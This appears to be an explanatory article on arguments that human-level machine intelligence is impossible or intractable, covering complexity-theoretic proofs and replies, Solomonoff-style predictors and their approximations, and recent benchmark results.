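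The fourth premise could mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no possible mathematics can. Rapaport argues that the book needs the second claim but supports only the first. The book cites the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable as an example of mathematical impossibility, but gives no comparable proof about complex systems. Instead, it argues that the advance required would be greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out. One of its sources, a textbook by Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, describes complex systems as algorithmic.

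Being unable to imagine how a machine could do something has been a poor guide to whether one could. Kashtan quotes Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to fit the meaning of what people said to it. The machines he knew worked by the pressure and collision of parts, and Kashtan suggests that he saw no way to get meaning from such mechanisms. Landgrebe and Smith write in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. By 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did respond this way, although he denied that it understood what it was saying.

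### Unpredictable does not mean uncomputable

The book argues that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its results "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about how long the calculation takes, but it more naturally describes growing errors, which even a very simple program can produce. One such program starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one part in a trillion ruins the forecast after about 40 steps. The rule is still computable, because a program given the exact starting value as a fraction can calculate every later value exactly.

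We can also imitate an unpredictable system without forecasting it. Two runs of a good weather simulation that start with slightly different temperatures soon give different weather, but both can be realistic. To talk as well as a person, a machine only has to say something a sensible person might have said, not predict what a particular person will say next.

Building something also does not require a complete mathematical account of how it behaves. Rapaport points out that the book's own examples of hard-to-analyse systems include steam engines and computers, which people build all the time.

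### Landgrebe and Smith's answers to objections

One objection uses the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't show that training will find this network, and that complex systems lack the fixed function and fixed range of inputs the theorems assume. The first reply is correct, so the objection shows at most that such a network exists, but the reply doesn't show that training will fail to find it.

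A second objection starts from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so such a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith give three answers:

- Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem.
- A simulation would need the equations and exact initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the brain's surroundings, and nobody can obtain these.
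- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open environment.

The third answer sets too high a standard. An exact simulation of a person, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would be as intelligent as that person. It would not need to predict its environment any better than the person does.

The second answer makes the claim one about what people can discover. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, claim only that nobody can obtain models of a complex system's dynamics. They write that they do not claim the dynamics are "uncomputable once known". It is hard to prove that no future method could produce such models. The answer also depends on the third premise, because a detailed model of the brain is necessary only if there is no other way to build a general machine.

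Landgrebe and Smith also answer people who point to rising benchmark scores. They cite audits that found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the answers in training, so a high score may not show general ability. They concede that a bad test does not show that models lack the ability either, but they predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with material absent from their training. Yet they acknowledge that models achieve measurable, though more modest, results on tests designed to keep the answers out of training data, which is some evidence against the prediction.

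### Is human cognition computable?

Nobody has proved that the mind is computable. The argument from physics depends on Deutsch's conjecture. Kashtan calls a similar argument, that the mind must be a mechanism because everything in nature is one, "too cheap". That argument relies on a general principle rather than a theory of how the mind works or a machine that can imitate it.

Penrose thinks that consciousness depends on quantum processes and that explaining it may require a revolution in physics. Known quantum effects would not make thinking uncomputable, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer to any accuracy, though sometimes extremely slowly. Penrose therefore needs new physics that no program can simulate, and his main reason for expecting it is the argument from Gödel's theorem.

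Even an uncomputable brain would not by itself rule out a machine that matches people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boyer argued in 1983 that everything a person ever says or does is finite, so a program could contain all of it. Lucas replied that what a person could do matters too, not just what the person does. But a person can distinguish only finitely many inputs in a lifetime, so a finite table could list the person's response to every possible series of inputs, or the probabilities of different responses to any chosen accuracy. A program can contain any finite table, so some program would behave like that person in every situation the person could meet.

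A table of replies to every 1,000-character message written with 30 different characters would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries, so nobody could fill it in or build it. But because such a table is possible in principle, uncomputable thinking could not produce behaviour over a human lifetime that no program can match. It might still let a brain do in a small space what a program could do only if it were impossibly large.

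## The claim that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

A program that behaves exactly as a person would may exist, but engineers would still have to find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no feasible procedure can learn such a program from examples of human behaviour, even under ideal conditions. Landgrebe and Smith also hold that nobody can obtain the models a general machine would need, but van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation and offer a theorem about how long the learning would take.

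### Tractable and intractable problems

A problem is *tractable* if some program solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning at most about *nᶜ* steps, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a fixed number. Otherwise it is *intractable*. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in less than a thousandth of a second for an input of 60 or 90 bits. A method that takes 2*ⁿ* steps needs about 37 years for 60 bits and 39 billion years for 90.

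This learning problem is computable even if it is intractable. With unlimited time, an engineer could run every program up to a certain length on the examples, with a time limit for each, and keep the one that did best. Putnam's and Legg's theorems, by contrast, apply even to learners with unlimited time.

Tractability describes how a method's running time grows as inputs get longer, not how long it takes at any particular length. A method that takes 1.001ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time, but it needs only about 22,000 steps for an input of 10,000 bits.

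Nobody knows how to prove outright that problems of this kind are intractable, so computer scientists compare them with a class called NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems, such as whether a school can have a timetable without clashes, for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

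### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example is a pair (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation, given as a string of *n* bits, and *b* is something a person might do in it. Behaviours come from a finite set B, and a smaller subset Bₛ contains those that people may display in situation *s*.

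Dr. Ingenia also has a limit K on the length of her program. Her method must produce a program A of at most K bits for which

Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

where the probability is over situations drawn from D. The fraction |Bₛ| / |B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is one that people may display. The method need not always succeed, but it must do so with probability at least δ(n).

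Both ε and δ may be very small, as long as they are *non-negligible*, meaning that for some fixed number *d* they are at least 1/nᵈ once *n* is large enough. For *n* = 100 and *d* = 2, this minimum is 1 in 10,000. If every situation is a yes-or-no question with one human answer, the program then has to be right 50.01 per cent of the time, and the method may fail in 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts.

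The other conditions also make Dr. Ingenia's task easier. The data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a program that meets the standard is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have a harder task, so if hers is intractable, theirs is too.

### The reduction

The proof shows that a fast method for this learning problem would also solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. There, the data are strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and there is a size limit *k*. One of two things is true:

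- *Perfect.* Some fast program of at most *k* bits always gives the right label.
- *Chance.* No program of at most *k* bits is right more than half of the time, except by a negligible margin.

The problem is to determine which case holds. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this is NP-hard, even though the cases are so far apart.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. We can use it on any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

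1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to *k*.
2. Run the learning method on samples of the data to get a program A.
3. Test A on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program does noticeably better than chance, and "chance" otherwise.

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so each run of the method has at least a small probability of finding one that beats chance. If that probability is one in ten thousand, the chance that 100,000 runs all fail is about one in 22,000. In the chance case, no program of at most *k* bits has a noticeable advantage, so the method cannot produce a program that has one. Reliably distinguishing 50.01 per cent from 50 takes billions of test samples, but ten billion is only n⁵ when *n* = 100, so the procedure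 still takes polynomial time.

This procedure uses random samples and has a small chance of error, so the contradiction depends on the assumption that no fast randomised method of this kind can solve every problem in NP (written NP ⊄ BPP). Most computer scientists believe this too, but it is also unproven. Putnam's and Legg's theorems need no such assumption.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They argue that such systems seem human-like only because people test them too gently, and that the systems are wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole, which their intractability claim rules out.

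### A hard problem with easy cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those may not be the instances people need to solve.

Suppose a host has to choose dinner guests under a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of its alternatives to hold. One condition might be "Ann comes or Bob comes", and another "Bob stays away or Carla comes". The general problem, called satisfiability, is NP-hard even if no condition has more than three alternatives.

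Finding a guest list is easy when each condition has two alternatives. The host can try leaving Ann out. He must then invite Bob to meet the first condition and Carla to meet the second. He follows these forced choices until they stop or contradict each other. If they stop without a contradiction, every condition involving the guests decided so far is met, so he can keep these choices and move on to another guest. If they contradict each other, he tries inviting Ann instead, and if that fails too, no guest list works. With three alternatives, leaving Ann out may only narrow a condition down to two others, so the host has to guess, and the number of combinations can double with each guess.

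A host whose conditions always have two alternatives never meets a hard case, even though each of his problems is an instance of an NP-hard problem. Every NP problem may even be easy in typical cases and hard only in rare ones. Complexity theorists call this possible world Heuristica, and nobody has ruled it out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) uses the same example to explain what is wrong with the argument from the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the learning problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The first step of the reduction would then be invalid, because it applies the method to data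 the method was never meant for.

The proof works if the method has to succeed on every such distribution. But then it concerns learning any fast-computable behaviour, which is much harder than learning how people behave. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that this general task is probably intractable.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof depends little on people by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics does not change, so the same reasoning would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The argument would even apply to the trivial task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

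The proof gives Dr. Ingenia perfect data but requires her method to work for every distribution. It therefore doesn't show that her task is at least as easy as that of an engineer who has imperfect data but only needs to learn how people behave.

One defence of the proof is that its distributions are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to generate the data. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij's group treats this as significant. But a fast program can generate gibberish as easily as conversation, so the restriction excludes very little. Human behaviour has far more structure than this restriction requires. For example, people who play chess make legal moves, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences.

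### What a repaired proof would need

A theorem about human behaviour has to define it mathematically, and the existing theorem uses a poor standard for what counts as human-like. Suppose the situations are questions, people may answer at least half of them with "I don't know", and the possible behaviours are all strings of 100 characters. Almost all of these strings are nonsense, so a random one is hardly ever a human answer. A program that always replies "I don't know" beats chance by nearly 50 percentage points without learning anything, so one line of code solves the supposedly intractable task for this part of human behaviour. A higher standard would exclude this program, but someone would still have to prove that people's behaviour is hard to learn by that standard.

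A repaired proof would also have to account for a learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, whose design suits natural images. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a result about all possible data is weak evidence about a learner whose bias suits the data we have.

In the extreme case, the bias could be the answer itself. If human behaviour is computable, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, there is a "learner" that ignores its data and immediately outputs a program that behaves as people do. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but because it exists, a single fixed distribution can't be intractable to learn in the formal sense. Legg's predictors can likewise have a single sequence built in, so the difficulty arises only for a family of sequences. A repaired theorem would therefore need a family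 of possible human behaviours, varied enough that no built-in knowledge covers them all. Such a family is conceivable, since children adapt to very different languages and cultures, but children also learn these in a few years.

Another possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow algorithms. If a person can carry out any procedure, some human behaviour may be as hard to learn as the strings in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key of a cipher, prediction may be impossible, but failing to guess an unknown key does not show a lack of intelligence. People may also use only algorithms that they or others have already written down, in which case a learner could find them in its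 data.

### The limit on program length

The reduction also depends heavily on the limit K. In Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program looks at certain bits of the input and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a rule of this kind that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a short enough program can express one.

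A plain program for such a rule needs little more than *n* bits, one to record whether each input bit counts. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and we fit a rule to 100,000 samples from the perfect case. The fitted rule can be wrong about a new input only if that input is not a combination of earlier ones. Any series of samples contains at most 1,000 such inputs, so on average the fitted rule is wrong about at most 1 per cent of new inputs.

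An engineer with room for slightly more than *n* bits can therefore learn the rules that make the proof work. The rules are hard to learn only when K, which van Rooij and colleagues describe as the available computer memory, is smaller than that, and they note that Dr. Ingenia can buy more. A neural network with ten million 16-bit parameters takes up 160 million bits, 2,000 times as many as a 10,000-character description of a situation. The theorem is correct as stated, because it covers every value of K, but these examples give no reason to think that learning is hard for an engineer with plenty of memory.

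Proving that learning is intractable would take a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, as far as anyone knows. Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2021 that if typical instances of NP problems are easy, then learning is feasible for all data that a small circuit can generate. So in Heuristica, finding the shortest program could be intractable even if finding a good one is feasible.

The stronger assumption, from cryptography, is that secure ciphers exist. Suppose each situation is a number, and the behaviour is one bit of that number's encryption under a fixed secret key. A short, fast program that contains the key can compute every answer. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible method can predict new answers from examples noticeably better than chance, however long a program it may use. So if secure ciphers exist, no feasible method can learn every behaviour that a fast program can compute.

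Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) have since strengthened a hardness result from the 2022 paper to nearly the best possible. The result concerns an abstract combinatorial problem, so it doesn't help extend the argument from arbitrary data to data on human behaviour.

### An objection from evolution

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that a physical process has already produced creatures that talk. If producing them is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such a coincidence.

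This is a good reply to the claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable by any method. It is weaker against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet to work with, which engineers do not have. Intractability describes how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so one success at one size doesn't show either that the problem is tractable or that the success was a fluke.

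### Which limit survives

Learning arbitrary behaviour from data can still be shown to be intractable. This follows from NP ⊄ BPP if program length is tightly limited, and from the existence of secure ciphers if it is not. Nobody has proved that learning human behaviour in particular is intractable, and nobody seems to have published a repair to the proof that would show this. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether the task is tractable.

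The theorem therefore doesn't support the prediction that all systems built in the near future will be decoys. Careful tests may still show that particular systems differ from people, but that is evidence about the systems tested, and later systems may differ less.

Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. Even if thinking is computation, it doesn't follow that engineers will eventually reproduce it, because a program can exist without anyone having a feasible way to find it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

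Even a repaired theorem would apply only to machines that learn by imitating people. A chess program that learns by playing against itself uses no examples of human play, and it can beat every human player with moves no human would choose. An AGI might likewise match people's abilities without behaving like them.

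## Computable methods that settle for less than universality

Every computable predictor misses some computable patterns, but designers can choose which patterns to give up and how much computing time to use on the rest. Researchers have tried several compromises, including searching all short programs and training neural networks on the output of random programs.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program of *l* bits a 2⁻ˡ share of the computer's time. Like the weights in Solomonoff's mixture, these shares add up to at most one. Whenever a program outputs a candidate, the search checks it and stops if it is correct.

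Suppose a 20-bit program would find a solution in one second, including the check. The program gets about a millionth of the computer's time, so the search takes 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If the shortest suitable program has 40 bits, the search takes about 35,000 years. The search finishes sooner only if another program finds a solution first.

The factor of 2ˡ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. If a 20-bit program solves every problem of size *n* in *n*³ steps, Levin search needs about a million times *n*³ steps, which is still polynomial. Apart from fixed factors like this, Levin search is as fast as any program, including programs nobody has discovered. If P = NP, Levin search is already a polynomial-time method for finding the host's guest list whenever one exists.

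The method cannot replace a universal predictor because it relies on checking candidate answers. Multiplying two numbers shows whether they are the right factors, but no finite calculation on the data can show that a predictor has made its last error. AIXItl has a similar difficulty checking programs that estimate their own future reward, so it searches for proofs.

### The speed prior

Solomonoff's mixture weights programs by length alone, so a program that needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps gets the same weight as one of the same length that finishes immediately. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior*, in which each doubling of a program's running time halves its weight.

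The speed prior gives a string *x* the probability that a machine running a random program writes *x* within a random time limit. The machine reads its program from coin tosses, as in Solomonoff's definition, but first draws the time limit, which is 2ᵏ steps with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Each program bit it reads halves the limit. A program of *l* bits that writes *x* in *T* steps contributes about 2⁻²ˡ/*T*, because each bit halves both the chance of tossing that program and the chance that the time limit is long enough.

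This weight bounds the total loss, as in Solomonoff's mixture. If a 100-bit program takes *n*³ steps to write the first *n* symbols of a sequence, the speed prior's loss on the first million symbols is at most about 200 + 60 = 260 bits. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps instead, the bound grows by one bit per symbol, which guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

Very large time limits have a very small total probability, so a program can ignore them and still approximate the speed prior as accurately as desired. The speed prior is therefore computable, and Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that it never learns. Like Legg's fixed predictor for time-bounded sequences, the speed prior gives up on patterns that take too long to compute, but it penalizes them gradually instead of using a cutoff. It is still impractical, because the obvious calculation takes exponentially many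 steps on irregular data.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, gives up far more patterns but is fast enough to use. It assumes that the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last *D* bits, though the number that matter can vary. If the last bit is a 1, for example, it may be enough, but if it is a 0, the bit before it may matter too. We can draw such a rule as a tree.

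For each context, the method counts how often a 1 has followed it, and predicts a 1 with probability (ones + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of times the context has occurred. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, a close relative of Laplace's rule. The method then averages the predictions of all possible trees. At each point where a tree could branch, half the weight goes to stopping there and half to branching. There are 458,330 trees with *D* = 5, but they share the same counts, so each new bit requires only six updates, one for each context length from zero to five.

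With *D* = 2, the method learns both 010101… and the repeating 0011 that the improved version of Laplace's rule could not learn. But with *D* = 24, it cannot learn a sequence that repeats 25 zeros followed by a 1, even though a very short program generates it. The next bit is a 0 after 24 zeros and a 1 after 25, but the method uses only the last 24 bits, which are all zeros in both cases. It ends up giving 0 and 1 a probability of about one half each at these two positions, and so loses about two bits in every 26.

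### Monte Carlo AIXI

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used context tree weighting to build what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. Their agent predicts its next observation and reward with a version of context tree weighting that also conditions on its past actions.

The agent also needs a faster way to plan. With four possible actions and eight possible percepts, there are 32 combinations at each step and about 10¹⁵ possible futures ten steps ahead. The agent samples some of these futures instead of searching them all, and samples more often from actions that have looked good so far. As the number of samples grows, its estimates converge to the true values under its model. Within each sampled future, the agent updates the model as if the imagined percepts had occurred, so an action can look valuable because of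 what the agent would learn from it.

The test tasks included small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. The agent started without knowing the rules, learned to play the small games nearly as well as possible, and improved steadily at Pac-Man without mastering it. By 2015, researchers at DeepMind had trained deep neural networks on much larger problems, playing 49 Atari games from the images on the screen, with a method that drew little on AIXI.

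A shorter account of the same work, *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), claims that the approximation can largely preserve AIXI's generality. That claim is generous, since the agent can represent only environments with limited memory and plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. Veness and colleagues prove a more modest guarantee, a version of the loss bound for mixtures, which implies that if the mixture keeps predicting badly, none of its models predicts well.

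### Neural networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to train a neural network to behave like Solomonoff's predictor. They used *meta-learning*, which means training on many different tasks so that the network learns to adapt to new ones. Each task was a sequence generated by a different program. After training, the network's parameters stayed fixed, and it had to infer the pattern in each new sequence from the symbols so far.

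Random programs in a language with seven instructions generated the data. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and write up to 256 symbols. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. The experiments covered five types of network in three sizes. The types included transformers, which current language models use, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory.

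Larger networks predicted better, and networks of every size beat a baseline calculated from the programs that had generated the data, even though they never saw those programs. The baseline was the length of a shortened version of each program. This length gives an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor, which can lose at most about as many bits on a string as there are in any program that writes it. The limit is loose, so the result doesn't show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's predictor.

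A separate experiment allowed a more exact comparison by using data from randomly chosen context trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it after training on such data. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average many hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are this simple.

Networks trained on random programs also did better than guessing on other kinds of data, including 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, although the gain in accuracy on those tasks was small. Transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols failed to apply what they had learned to sequences of 1,024, while LSTMs did better.

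Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that this kind of training converges to the normalised version of M if training always finds the best network and the data, the network size and the limits on the programs all grow without bound. They call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic and do not claim that their networks are universal. With fixed limits, even perfect training would produce only the best predictor for programs within those limits. Every network along the way is also a program, so Putnam's theorem applies to it.

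*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal form of this training, in which the learner considers every program and every possible distribution over programs. This ideal is also uncomputable, and the paper acknowledges that its suggestions may all be impractical.

### How much an approximation can lose

A trained network is never exactly the ideal mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a small difference between them adds little loss on average but can add an enormous amount in a rare environment.

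Suppose we take the ideal mixture, choose an opening string to which it gives a probability of one in a million, and replace its next 10,000 predictions along one continuation of that string with fair coin tosses. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, and only one sequence in a million begins with the string, so the average loss increases by at most 0.01 bits. Almost any test would miss the change. But in an environment that always produces that string and continuation, the altered predictor guesses at random 10,000 times in a row and loses 10,000 bits. If the environment has a weight of about one in a million, the ideal mixture would lose at most about 20 bits there in total.

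For a universal mixture, the damage that a fixed average error can do roughly doubles with each extra bit of the environment's complexity. An approximation can therefore do far worse than the ideal while being almost indistinguishable from it on average, which adds to Neth's objection that two computable approximations may disagree forever. Li and Teng prove that such bad predictors exist, but they don't prove that training tends to produce them.

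They also prove a more reassuring result about changes in the data. If no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the average squared error exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most an amount of order log *C* plus *C* times the original gap in loss. This supports adding training data for rare but important tasks.

### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

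Large language models also learn by predicting the next symbol in very diverse data. Wan and Mei (2025) claim in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's M and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. Their argument has four steps.

1. A model that gives a text a high probability can compress it into a short code.
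2. A program that contains this code can use the model to unpack the text and then continue it.
3. Such programs are among those that M adds up, so their combined weight is a lower bound on M.
4. Training reduces the model's loss, which shortens the code and raises the lower bound.

A rising lower bound may still be far below M. By Wan and Mei's formula, the code needs two bits per token (a word or part of a word) on top of the model's loss, so each token lowers the bound by another factor of about four relative to the model's probabilities. Because the model is computable, M never falls below a fixed fraction of those probabilities. After 1,000 tokens, M is larger than the bound by a factor of roughly 2²⁰⁰⁰, apart from a constant. A more efficient code would remove this problem.

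A more serious objection is that the construction works for any computable predictor, including one that treats all data as fair coin tosses. The resulting mixture essentially repeats the original predictor's predictions. The argument therefore shows nothing specific to language models. It is an example of Sterkenburg's point that every learning algorithm approximates some version of M.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue the opposite. They point out that Wan and Mei's later version of the argument assumes that the lower bound is already close to M, and that the usual training objective rewards a model for matching its training data but includes no preference for short programs. They accept that a network could still learn such a preference.

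In one test of this, 26 language models predicted sequences made up of three different digits. The sequences came from a list of 177,591 simple programs, such as repeating patterns and rules that depend on the last two symbols. Each model was compared with the KT rule applied to the whole sequence, which only counts how often each symbol has occurred. A mixture that gives this rule a weight of one tenth can lose at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than the rule. Every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence of 24 symbols. The best model lost 4.5 bits more than the rule, the median model 36.5, and the worst 128. Giving each digit a probability of one third would lose at most 38 bits more than the rule, so at least one model must have been confidently wrong.

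A model can exceed the 3.32-bit limit and still approximate Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff's mixture weights the counting rule by the length of its program. If that program takes 50 bits, the mixture may lose up to about 50 bits more than the rule. Longer sequences are a better test, because a universal mixture's extra loss must stay below some fixed bound however long the sequence is. Over 256 symbols, the extra loss of the three best models levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits, while that of other models kept growing. This is some evidence that those other models don't approximate Solomonoff induction, though no finite test can show that their losses would keep growing forever.

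The test also used language models in an unusual way. It ignored the probability they assigned to anything but the three digits, which for one model was up to 83 per cent. The largest model had 35 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger systems. Zenil's group also developed the program-search methods that the paper recommends instead.

A smaller experiment in the same paper weakens the paper's case for Solomonoff's weighting. Several methods predicted the next 64 bits of a sequence from its first 16. A small transformer was right 54 per cent of the time. A mixture of matching programs from a list, weighted by length as Solomonoff proposed, was right 65 per cent of the time, and a mixture with equal weights was right 75 per cent of the time. The mixtures had a large advantage because the right program was on their list. But the preference for shorter programs, the distinctive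 part of Solomonoff's idea, made the predictions less accurate.

A simpler reason why an ordinary language model cannot be a universal predictor is that it can read only a limited number of recent symbols, a weakness it shares with context tree weighting. For example, a model that reads only the last million symbols cannot learn a sequence that repeats 1,000,001 zeros followed by a 1, even though a short program generates it. A million zeros can come before either symbol, so the model will make at least one error in every repetition unless it can keep notes elsewhere. However, one error in a million symbols would hardly ever matter in practice.

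### Legg's view of practical machine intelligence

Legg thought that very intelligent machines might be possible despite his theorems. In the last chapter of his thesis, he argued that if the brain is essentially a machine, as it appears to be, it is certainly not the most intelligent one that could exist. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses 25 watts, whereas a supercomputer can fill a large hall and use ten megawatts. Signals travel about four million times faster along the wires in a chip than along nerve fibres. He said that building a very intelligent machine might still be beyond our abilities, and claimed only that nobody could completely rule it out.

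Given his theorems, he ruled out aiming to predict every sequence up to even a moderate complexity. He wanted efficient predictors for sequences that need limited resources, but left open how best to define that class. He suspected that the breakthrough might come from someone first discovering an elegant and powerful algorithm, then defining the class as the sequences it predicted well.

Current neural networks fit part of this description. Researchers have found by experiment that these networks predict many kinds of data well, but nobody has an exact account of which patterns they can learn.

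Legg also discussed routes that need no general theory of prediction. Engineers could simulate a brain by copying its basic parts and connections, without understanding how the whole produces intelligence. They could also use artificial evolution, starting with trivial tasks and slowly adding more complex ones, following the Legg–Hutter measure. He was less impressed by attempts to scale down AIXI, and wrote in 2008 that none had come close to its theoretical power.

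Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. At the end of 2011 he published a forecast for human-level AGI with a mean of 2028 and a most likely date of 2025. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave human-level AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. These forecasts are consistent with his theorems, because a machine could surpass people without being able to learn every sequence up to some complexity.

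### General systems without a universal theory

Recent test results show how far systems have come without such a theory. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover by acting. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among the leading AI systems at the test's release in March. The foundation's September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

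The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

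Neither kind of score can confirm or refute the theorems. For any finite test, some program can get a perfect score by looking up the right responses in a table. A perfect score is compatible with Putnam's theorem, and a score of 0.5 per cent was not evidence that a theoretical limit kept the systems from doing better.

The scores are also weak evidence of how general a system is in Legg's sense, because ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles that people can solve, not a sample of all the patterns that short programs can generate. The large difference between Astra's two scores shows that the software around a model affects what it can do. Legg's lower bound applies to the whole predictor, so the predictor's length has to include that software as well as the model.
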